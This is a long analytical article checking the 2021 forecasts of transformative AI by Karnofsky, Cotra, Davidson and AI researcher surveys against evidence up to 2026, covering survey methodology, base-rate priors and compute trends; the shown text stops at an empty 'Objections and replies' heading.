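# The evidence behind the 2021 forecasts of transformative AI, checked against progress to 2026

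## What was forecast in 2021, and what the terms mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term in 2016 to explain which risks from advanced AI it wanted to work on. Over the next five years its staff wrote several long technical reports on when such AI might arrive. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, summarised them in a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. *AI Timelines*, which he published in September 2021, gave his overall conclusion that the chance of transformative AI was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

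### The numbers and where they came from

Three of Karnofsky's sources attach probabilities to dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and when someone could afford it. She based the first estimate on the human brain and other biological quantities, which she called "biological anchors". Her colleague Tom Davidson estimated the probability using only how long and how hard people had tried to build such AI without success, which he called a semi-informative prior. The table gives the figures as Karnofsky reported them.

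| Source | What the source dates | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | Programs that match people at virtually any cognitive task | 8% | 13% | 20% |
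| Karnofsky's own forecast | Transformative AI | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

His figures are close to those in the first two rows, but nearly four times Davidson's for 2060 and more than three times Davidson's for 2100. An equal-weight average of the three sources would be about 38% by 2060 and 57% by 2100, so he did not simply average them, and he gave no other formula for combining them.

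Karnofsky's table lists Davidson's work under a separate heading, "angles on the burden of proof", next to studies of long-run economic growth and of past hype about AI. These studies address whether transformative AI this century is such a strange idea that it needs extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky concluded from Davidson's work that nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon, because the history of AI is short and investment is rising fast. That is a fair reading but a slightly convenient one, since a prior is normally a starting point. A reader who started at 13% by 2060 would want to know why a survey and a model of training costs should raise that to 50%, and the essay has no step that explains this.

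Karnofsky seems, from other posts in the series, to have given Cotra's model the most weight. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), he wrote that forecasts of this kind have to rely on "intuition, guesswork and judgment". He called the survey consistent with his view but "potentially not very informative", partly because respondents had given far later dates when asked a nearly identical question. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he called Cotra's model the most informative forecast he had. He suspected that its dates were too late, but he preferred to be cautious, and his best guesses ended up similar to hers. Changes in the model's inputs since 2020 therefore matter more than anything else in the table.

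The 2036 figure is also older than the reports. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, recorded that in 2016 the organisation had put the chance at 10% or more by 2036, a date chosen simply because it was twenty years ahead. Cotra told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview for his podcast AXRP that the exact year was "a little arbitrary" for this reason, and that she and her colleagues already suspected the 10% was right when she began. Her work did not overturn that number, but the 2016 and 2021 estimates are not independent.

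### What would count

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. People kept taking this to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, so Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to show the intended size. On his charts, the change after the Industrial Revolution is much larger than any that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Muehlhauser added that the full effect need not have arrived by the forecast date, as long as developments in AI have made it more or less inevitable. Similarly, the effects of industrialisation may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, though most of them were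 still to come.

By 2021 the definition of transformative AI had become looser, as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Cotra needed a definition she could model. She told Filan that she counted AI as transformative if it made the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. That would raise annual growth from just under 3% to about 30%. She deliberately didn't specify what the software would look like, to avoid arguments over whether it had to be a single program or whether it could love.

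Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), focused on one kind of transformative AI, which he called PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is a system, or a collection of systems, that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". He reasoned that a shortage of human minds currently limits innovation. Software that did the work of researchers could copy itself, run faster, and find cheaper ways to make more of itself, so more ideas would lead to more researchers, who would produce more ideas. He thought this could happen well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning software that can do any intellectual task a person can.

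Grace and colleagues told respondents that the survey's milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They noted that this definition is stricter than those in earlier surveys, one of which required only that a machine carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

AI could easily meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. A set of AI systems might read the literature, pick the problems, design experiments, run them in robotic laboratories and write up the results with no human researcher involved, yet be unable to nurse a patient or fix the plumbing in an old house. These systems would count as PASTA but not as HLMI, since people would still do some tasks better. If drug approvals also take ten years and new factories take five, the world economy may keep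 growing at 3% for a good while, in which case the systems would not meet Cotra's threshold either.

Karnofsky addressed the mismatch in a footnote, where he wrote that all the probabilities in his table refer to something at least as capable as PASTA, so if anything they understate the chance of PASTA. This is clearly right for HLMI, because "every task" includes research, but it is less clear for Cotra's definition. She told Filan that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a human overall and have gaps in its abilities. Such AI could conceivably take over enough ordinary paid work to raise growth sharply for a time while people still direct the science.

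### Computation as a measure of progress

Cotra's model and most of the evidence since 2021 that bears on it use a few computing terms. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that start out random. In training, a computer runs the network on an example, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next output a little better. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times.

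A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A thousand chips that each sustain 10^14 FLOP per second will do just under 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days. Because the totals are so large, people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

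More chips are not the only way to get a better model. Researchers also find methods that reach the same result with less arithmetic, and algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If the requirement halves every year (a round number for illustration), then after three years 10^24 FLOP buys what would have taken 8 × 10^24 at the start. Effective compute puts the two together:

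effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms since a base year

A developer who uses ten times as much training compute as in the base year, with algorithms four times as efficient, has forty times the effective compute. The figure is meaningless without its base year. It also depends on an estimate of efficiency gains on particular tasks, and the gains may be larger or smaller on others.

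The research organisation Epoch AI explained in a piece on Cotra's model that, if computation is the key bottleneck, one can replace a vague question about transformative AI with a concrete one about FLOP. Cotra estimated when the training computation would become affordable, and acknowledged that this was a stand-in for when transformative AI would arrive. She told Filan that it could come sooner, for instance through many specialised systems working together, or later, if suitable data and training environments were missing.

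### The chance per year

Cumulative probabilities hide how a forecast spreads its risk over time. To recover the yearly chance, take the probability that transformative AI has still not arrived at the end of a period, divide it by the same probability at the start, and spread the result evenly over the years between. With *S* for the probability of no arrival so far and *n* for the number of years:

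yearly chance = 1 − (S at end ÷ S at start)^(1/n)

If we take "more than 10%" to mean exactly 10%, *S*, the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived, falls from 1 in 2021 to 0.9 in 2036, 0.5 in 2060 and one third in 2100. The chance that it arrives in any one year, given that it has not arrived before, is then about 0.7% until 2036, 2.4% from 2036 to 2060, and 1.0% from 2060 to 2100.

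The fall after 2060 makes sense because if decades of cheap computation have not produced transformative AI by then, that suggests a lack of computation was not the obstacle. The jump in 2036 results partly from the wording. Cotra's own best guess for that year was 18%, and using 18% instead of 10% changes the first two rates to 1.3% and 2.0%, a much gentler rise.

At 0.7% a year, the forecast implied only about a 3.5% chance that transformative AI would arrive in the five years to 2026, so its absence is almost no evidence against the forecast. With no other change to the forecast, the chance of arrival by 2036 would now be about 7%, because a third of the time has passed.

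### Judging a probability before its date

Waiting fifteen years, until 2036, would not settle much either. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the result will favour a forecaster who said 10% over one who said 50% by only 1.8 to 1, because the first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 50%. The forecast was also meant to be used in the meantime.

The inputs, however, can be checked now. Karnofsky argued for watching underlying quantities instead of how impressive AI seems. He compared AI progress to a pan of water that has gone from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, which has no bubbles yet but will predictably boil at 212. He doubted that capabilities would improve in an order that made progress easy to judge, since computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. For AI, the quantities to watch are hardware prices, spending on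 training runs and algorithmic efficiency, and Cotra's model projected a path for each. The analogy is imperfect because the boiling point of water is known, while Cotra's estimates of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

A source may also have made predictions that fall due earlier. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years of the 2016 survey, or by 2026. The accuracy of these predictions is evidence about the judgement of the people who also gave dates for HLMI, though someone who was right about translation software can still be wrong about when machines will be able to do everything.

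One can also run the same method again with different numbers. An early example is *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which put forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting contest, into Cotra's model. The model then gave earlier dates for transformative AI than the forecasters themselves gave overall. The gap cannot come from the inputs they supplied, so they either doubted the rest of the model or gave weight to things outside it. A rerun corrects the inputs but not the model's structure. If affordable computation is not enough to produce transformative AI, the date will be wrong even with perfect data on chip prices.

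### The red-teaming post and the missing consensus

Two outsiders, Grilo and Holm (2022), made the most careful early check of how the forecast was put together. They looked for faults in the essay as part of a training exercise and published the result, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. They mainly criticised the presentation, arguing that "a new, qualitatively different future" is too vague to compare with other forecasts or check against events, and should be replaced by a list of criteria or a single condition like Cotra's growth rate. They also wanted Karnofsky to state how much weight he gave each source and to defend his remark that the mismatch in definitions is not a major issue. Six of the nine works in the summary table came from Open Philanthropy, as Karnofsky had disclosed.

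Grilo and Holm checked his figures against the sources and found them accurate to about one significant digit. They also showed how wide Cotra's own range was, which his table leaves out. She thought any probability from 2% to 45% by 2036 could be defensible, and her plausible medians ran from 2040 to 2090.

They then fitted probability curves to the three sources and combined them in several ways. The results ranged from 8% to 25% by 2036, from 11% to 42% by 2060 and from 18% to 80% by 2100. The forecast of 50% by 2060 is above their range for that year. Grilo and Holm attributed this partly to their curves, which they had fixed at 2036 and 2100 and which were less accurate in between, and they judged the forecast reasonable overall. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a range of 18% to 80% would have fit almost any forecast for 2100. Also, one of their weighting schemes gave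 Davidson's priors only 5% of the weight because the scheme favors narrow distributions and his was very wide, though a narrow distribution may just be overconfident.

The other common objection was that no body of experts supported the claim. Karnofsky conceded most of this, and agreed that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. Outside specialists had reviewed most of the reports, and he knew of no expert consensus that contradicted his numbers. But there was also none that supported them, because no field specialized in forecasting transformative AI. He did not think AI researchers alone could supply the missing expertise, and compared relying on them to asking oil companies to forecast climate change.

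He answered that people should act anyway. A field might take decades to form, and in early 2020 the people who extrapolated case counts did better than those who waited for COVID-19 to feel like an emergency. He could not see how a true but unfamiliar idea would ever gain a consensus if everybody ignored ideas that lacked one. Publishing a definite claim is also a good way to find people who can refute it.

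These reasons make a persuasive case for taking the possibility seriously, but they don't support the particular numbers, since each would apply just as well to a forecast of 3% by 2036. Karnofsky did say that his confidence had grown as the hypothesis survived the reports and their reviews. That is an argument about evidence, so it depends on how well the contents of those reports have held up.

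## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

The survey figures in Karnofsky's table come from a survey of machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research, and 21% replied. The questionnaire took about twelve minutes, and respondents were paid. The invitation did not mention the topic, because people with strong views on the future of AI might have been more likely to reply if it had.

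### How three answers become a curve

Some respondents to the HLMI question gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Others gave the probability that it would arrive within each of three fixed periods, the shortest of which was ten years. The two versions of the question are logically equivalent, but people asked for a number of years gave earlier dates. Grace and colleagues knew of no good reason to prefer either version, so they averaged over both.

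They then fitted a smooth curve F(t) to each person's points, where F(t) is the probability that HLMI has arrived *t* years after the survey. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters. Every curve in the family starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. For each respondent they chose the parameters that made this sum as small as possible:

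(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here the *p*s and *t*s are the probabilities and times in the person's three answers. Finally, they averaged all the curves year by year. The average reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45, which gives the median year of 2061.

The median year in an averaged forecast may not match any respondent's view. If one researcher thinks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 90% likely by 2040 and another thinks it is 10% likely, the average is 50% and 2040 becomes the median year, though neither researcher gives it a 50% chance. Actual respondents disagreed nearly this much. The median forecast was 28 years until HLMI among those who took their first degree in China and 76 years among those who took it in the United States.

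Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested these choices on data from a later wave. A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points, and some of the fits were terrible. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But the aggregate hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly. The method of averaging mattered more. Taking the median respondent's probability for each year, instead of the mean, always gave a more confident curve, with less chance of a very early or very late arrival. He was unsure which was better.

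### Every task, or every job

A smaller group of the 2016 respondents were asked instead about the "full automation of labor". Grace and colleagues defined this as the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. In the aggregate forecast, the probability of this reached 50% after 122 years, compared with 45 years for HLMI.

The two forecast dates were 77 years apart, and the gap has been more than fifty years in every survey wave since. The dates should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job.

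The 2016 respondents also estimated when machines would be able to replace AI researchers. The median was 80 years for people educated in Europe, 109 for those educated in Asia and 124 for North Americans. The Asian group's estimate is hard to reconcile with its expectation that machines would be better at every task within 30 years, since AI research is itself a task. This complicates Karnofsky's argument that a forecast for HLMI understates the chance of PASTA. The argument follows from the definitions, but the respondents expected AI research to be automated long after HLMI.

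Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote that they did not know what caused the gap between answers to the HLMI question and the question about jobs, but they pointed to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the question about jobs had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

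The first difference can hardly explain a gap of seventy years, unless respondents thought that a collapse of science was quite likely. The second is a more plausible explanation. Respondents who have just tried to imagine the last human job have a hard case in mind, but they can answer a question about "every task" without picturing any particular task. If so, the HLMI dates are probably too early, because respondents forgot the hard cases. Alternatively, the dates for jobs could be too late. Jobs bring to mind licences, unions and customers who want a human, and respondents may have allowed for these even though they were told in the later waves to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

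A less charitable explanation is that respondents didn't think much about either question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, questioned what they imagined happening between the two dates. On his reading, AI would do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations, yet the world would stay normal. He concluded that respondents seemed to be relying on a general sense that things will develop at a normal pace.

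Adamczewski published the raw answers from the 2023 wave, which show how much a question's wording can change the forecast. Each cell gives the median answer.

| | "In how many years is it 50% likely?" | "How likely is it within a fixed period?" |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

The 2023 survey also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they entered it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a median of 19 years to go, much closer to the HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the 93 years for full automation. This is weak evidence for the HLMI forecast, since each respondent described a single area of AI and the calculation ignores any acceleration.

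Adamczewski preferred to treat the two questions as two wordings of one question and pool the answers with equal weight, which gives a median year of 2073 for the 2023 wave. He worried that if the results were reported separately, readers would pick whichever one suited them. Of twenty articles he checked that cited the survey, seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the later one. The definitions also still cause some confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the gap correctly but gives HLMI the looser definition from an earlier survey, which covers only most professions and would make a large gap much less puzzling.

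I would not put much faith in 2073 either.

 Pooling two answers that contradict each other produces a compromise, and the compromise is not a third measurement.

### The waves after 2016

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from the autumn of 2019. The researchers contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML conferences and used forecasts from 296 of them. Their milestone was easier than HLMI because machines had to do only "almost all" economically relevant tasks, defined as more than 90%, better than the median person paid to do them. The median forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 when the 2016 answers were reanalysed in the same way, even though an easier milestone should arrive sooner.

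They also asked the 2016 respondents the original HLMI question again, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. This group's median year moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant in so small a group, but it is rare to have forecasts from the same people at two dates.

AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, has repeated the 2016 survey three times. The table gives the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

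| Fielded | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give 2136 for the 2016 survey, two years earlier than the original paper's 122 years would imply. The 2023 sample is much larger because they invited researchers who had published in six venues instead of two. The wider sample does not explain the earlier dates in 2023, since researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else.

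AI Impacts published the results of the last wave in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, then removed replies from people they had invited by mistake. The answers date from the end of 2024, about 21 months before publication, so they don't show how the same researchers would answer today.

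### Six predictions that can be checked

The table below lists six of the 32 narrower milestones from the 2016 survey. The predicted years are the respondents' medians, counted from mid-2016. Whether a system met a description is partly a matter of judgement, so the last column gives a prominent result that came close.

| Task | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
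| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No robot managed this by 2022 |
| Write simple, readable Python code from a specification | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed a human benchmark on 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by early 2023 |
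| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025 |

Respondents expected four of the software tasks within ten years, and their forecasts for these were too late by a few months to about five years. That is respectable for 2016, when no chatbot could write a coherent page. They were too optimistic about the laundry task. The Putnam prediction missed by about 25 years, and it was the only one of the six forecast to be roughly as far away as HLMI. This is only one case, but it suggests that accuracy about the next decade doesn't imply accuracy about the middle of the century.

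Later respondents still gave future dates for some tasks that AI systems could already do, as Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks in their 2023 survey, whether or not they thought AI had already done them, and the forecasts for transcribing speech and writing simple Python code were also still in the future. This is partly an artefact, because a gamma curve starts on the day of the survey and can never give a past date. But respondents were asked only whether one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to, which should have been easy to answer for simple Python code in October 2023.

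Of the 18 tasks compared with 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in the new waves. Perhaps respondents think in round numbers of years from now, so their predicted dates move later as time passes. Experts on other panels have also underestimated the speed of progress in software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

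### Who answers, and how much thought they have given it

Four out of five researchers invited to take the 2016 survey didn't respond, and nine out of ten didn't in 2024. Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 respondents with a random sample of nonrespondents. The nonrespondents averaged about 4,500 citations, against 2,700 for respondents, and had been in the field longer. Neither trait predicted when a person expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so these differences probably did little to bias the results. In 2017, Toby Walsh put an almost identical question to roboticists and other AI experts and got medians of 2065 and 2061 respectively, so the forecasts weren't specific to researchers at machine learning conferences.

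Nobody can check a survey sample for bias in traits that were not measured. According to the 2026 review of AGI forecasting, such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Portfolio reports that the last wave likely under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the organisers drew their sample. These researchers see new systems first, but they also have a financial stake in the outcome.

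Few respondents are specialists in HLMI timing. In 2016, a third said they had thought about it little or very little, and 8% a great deal. In 2023, 7.6% had thought about it extensively. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reasonably took this as reassurance that the sample was not full of people with an ideological stake, but it also means that most of the answers are quick guesses by people whose expertise is in something else. Regional differences also suggest guesswork. Respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those educated in North America in each of the first three waves, and it is hard to see what evidence about AI one group has that the other lacks.

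Averaging can cancel out individual errors, but not errors that respondents share, however large the sample. With 2,778 respondents, the statistical uncertainty in the average is small, but the answer still shifts by 69 years depending on whether the question asks about tasks or jobs.

### Why the dates moved

The median forecast for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, although OpenAI published GPT-3 and the training compute of the largest models grew enormously in that period. It then moved thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. If researchers had been following the underlying trends, much of the shift should have come before 2022. The timing is consistent with researchers reacting to products that everybody could try.

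The details of the shift fit this too. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both waves moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but a new understanding of the remaining technical obstacles should have shown up more clearly in these forecasts. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI also moved by just two years, from 2029 to 2027.

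Researchers can reasonably change their forecasts in response to products. Before ChatGPT, it was unclear how much general ability would come from training larger language models, and the answer was evidence about how hard HLMI is to build. But that evidence was public, and other forecasters used it too. For anyone who has already accounted for what the models can do, the researchers' change of mind is not a second, independent reason to expect HLMI sooner.

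Updating Karnofsky's table with the newer answers changes it less than the medians suggest. The published HLMI curve for 2023 gives a probability of 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Linear interpolation between those points gives roughly 29% by 2036, 56% by 2060 and 75% by 2100, compared with Karnofsky's figures of about 20%, 50% and 70%. The averaged curve is so flat that moving its midpoint thirteen years earlier adds only a few percentage points to the probability by 2060. The 2024 wave would presumably add a few more. Adamczewski's pooled curve, which gives equal weight to the question about jobs, gives only about 34% by 2060, well below the roughly 50% that Karnofsky took from the 2016 survey.

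## Estimates from base rates and long-run growth

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) estimates the probability of AGI without relying on AI researchers' opinions. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Each year, this person gets one letter giving the number of AI researchers, the computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. His definition of AGI also required it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

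### Laplace's rule and its repair

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked a similar question: how likely is the sun to rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the last *N* days? He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

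The same rule can be applied to years in which nobody built AGI. There were 64 of these by 2020, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021, and about 20% over the sixteen years to 2036.

Davidson thought this far too high. In 1956, before any failures, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The result also depends on how long each trial lasts. The ten-year figure drops to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

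His repair was to replace the initial one half with a much smaller first-trial probability, *p*. After *n* failures:

chance on the next trial = 1 / (1/p + n)

Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. With *p* at 1/300, which was Davidson's central choice, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. For the whole period to 2036, multiply the chances of failing in each of the sixteen years:

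363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

That leaves 16/379, or about 4%, for success.

The 64 failures lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, a cut of less than a fifth. In this framework, the long record of failure can't by itself justify a very low probability, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI must be far away. Someone who puts AGI by 2036 at 1% must have believed before the research started that it would probably take many centuries.

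Davidson thought it was also reasonable to count each failure double, which would lower the 4.2% to 3.6%.

### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson got a *p* of 1/300 by comparing AGI with four classes of past or present projects. With that value, there is an even chance of success within the first 299 trials, so the person in isolation would have put the median year for AGI at 2255.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
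|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years to complete | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | two in history | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields are pursuing now | about ten, with fewer than half of one expected per decade | below 1/100 | weakly informative |
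| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 open conjectures resolved each year | about 1/170 | least informative |

He combined them without a formula, favoured a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all the arguments "fairly weak". The list of successes also leaves out the fields that failed. He tried to allow for this omission in his cautious estimate.

The choice affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The chance by 2036 is 12% at 1/50, 8.9% at 1/100, and 1.5% at 1/1000.

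### Counting researchers and computation

Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as a trial, instead of each calendar year, because a year in 1960 involved a handful of researchers and a year in 2020 involved tens of thousands. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take, and because extra research usually brings diminishing returns.

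To set the scale, he assumed that the calendar version was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. AI publications had grown by about 11% a year for two decades. At that rate, each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years, which gives 159 by 2020 and another 40 by 2036. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

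The third version uses the computation in the largest training run, so Davidson needed a way to convert between research and computation. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. Total research effort had roughly doubled in that time. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

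His inputs then reduce to a short formula, where *D* is the number of further tenfold increases in the largest run:

chance of AGI = D / (27.3 + 17.7 + D)

The first number, 27.3, is the number of tenfold increases needed to reach even odds, starting from what a dollar could buy in 1956. The second is the number that had happened by the time OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. Davidson expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036. If the largest training run that year cost $100 million, *D* would be 3.3 and the chance would be about 7%. If it cost $100 billion, the chance would be about 12%.

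His central estimate for computation was 15%, which averages this result with those from versions that use biological quantities. One version gives even odds of AGI by the time a training run uses 10^24 FLOP, his estimate of the computation a human brain does in thirty years. Another starts counting failures at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks while engineers fix bugs. It reaches even odds at 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution. GPT-3 used only 300 times the starting amount, so this version counts few failures and gives a high probability.

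Davidson's figure takes its evolution estimate and its forecasts of prices and spending from Cotra, so it is less independent of her model than it appears in Karnofsky's table.

### How the versions became 8%, 13% and 20%

Davidson gave 30% of his initial weight each to calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He gave 25 of the 30 percentage points for computation to the versions that use biological quantities.

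He then adjusted the weights to reflect that AGI had not arrived by 2020. If two versions start with equal weight, and the chance of no AGI by then was 50% under one and 25% under the other, the first ends up with two thirds of the weight. Without this step, the forecaster's answers to differently phrased questions about the same event would contradict each other.

Davidson's central estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and Karnofsky also reported 13% for 2060. Davidson's low and high settings gave 1% and 18% by 2036, and 5% and 35% by 2100, so the central figures are much less certain than they look in a table.

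The slow rise after 2036 depends on what he assumed about the inputs. Growth in the number of researchers falls from 11% to 4.3% a year, spending on the largest run stays at $1 billion for the rest of the century, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. If spending kept rising instead, the same method would give more than 13% by 2060.

### Six more failures

If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar version will have six more failures, and the yearly chance will have fallen from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The chance of AGI by 2036 will fall to 10/379, or 2.6%, almost entirely because ten years will remain instead of sixteen.

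For the computation version, suppose the largest training run is now a thousand times bigger than GPT-3's, which requires growth of just over threefold a year. Davidson's central forecast allowed for 4.3 tenfold increases in sixteen years, and three of those increases would have happened in the first six. If hardware became cheaper at the rate he assumed, a run of that size would cost about $800 million, close to the $1 billion in his forecast for 2036.

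The next table shows his central case recalculated on that assumption, with the same pace of growth continuing to 2036. The number of researchers still grows at 11%.

| Version | Chance in 2021–2036, from 2020 | Chance in 2027–2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4% | 3% |
| Researcher-years | 8% | 5% |
| Computation, converted from research | 9% | 9% |
| Computation, human lifetime | 11% | 11% |
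| Computation, evolution | 16% | 16% |
| All versions, with Davidson's weights | 7% | 6% |

The combined figure in the first column is 7.4% before rounding, close to the 7.5% in Davidson's detailed results. He also calculated that, if there were no AGI by 2025, his central case would give a 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Faster growth in computation raises that to about 6%, even though another year has passed. The average yearly chance rises from roughly 0.5% to 0.6%.

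That is a small change for a thousandfold increase, because the formula treats each tenfold increase as one more draw from a range of several dozen, and most of the weight is on versions that ignore computation. The estimate also depends on the growth continuing. If the largest run in 2036 only matches Davidson's central forecast, the version converted from research gives a probability of AGI below 3% for the remaining ten years, because most of the increase has already happened without producing AGI.

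The lifetime version gave even odds that AGI would arrive by the time a training run reached Davidson's estimate of the computation in a human life up to the age of thirty. AGI has not arrived, although a run a thousand times the size of GPT-3's would use 300 times that amount. In his framework, this result reduces the version's weight but does not rule it out.

### Objections and replies

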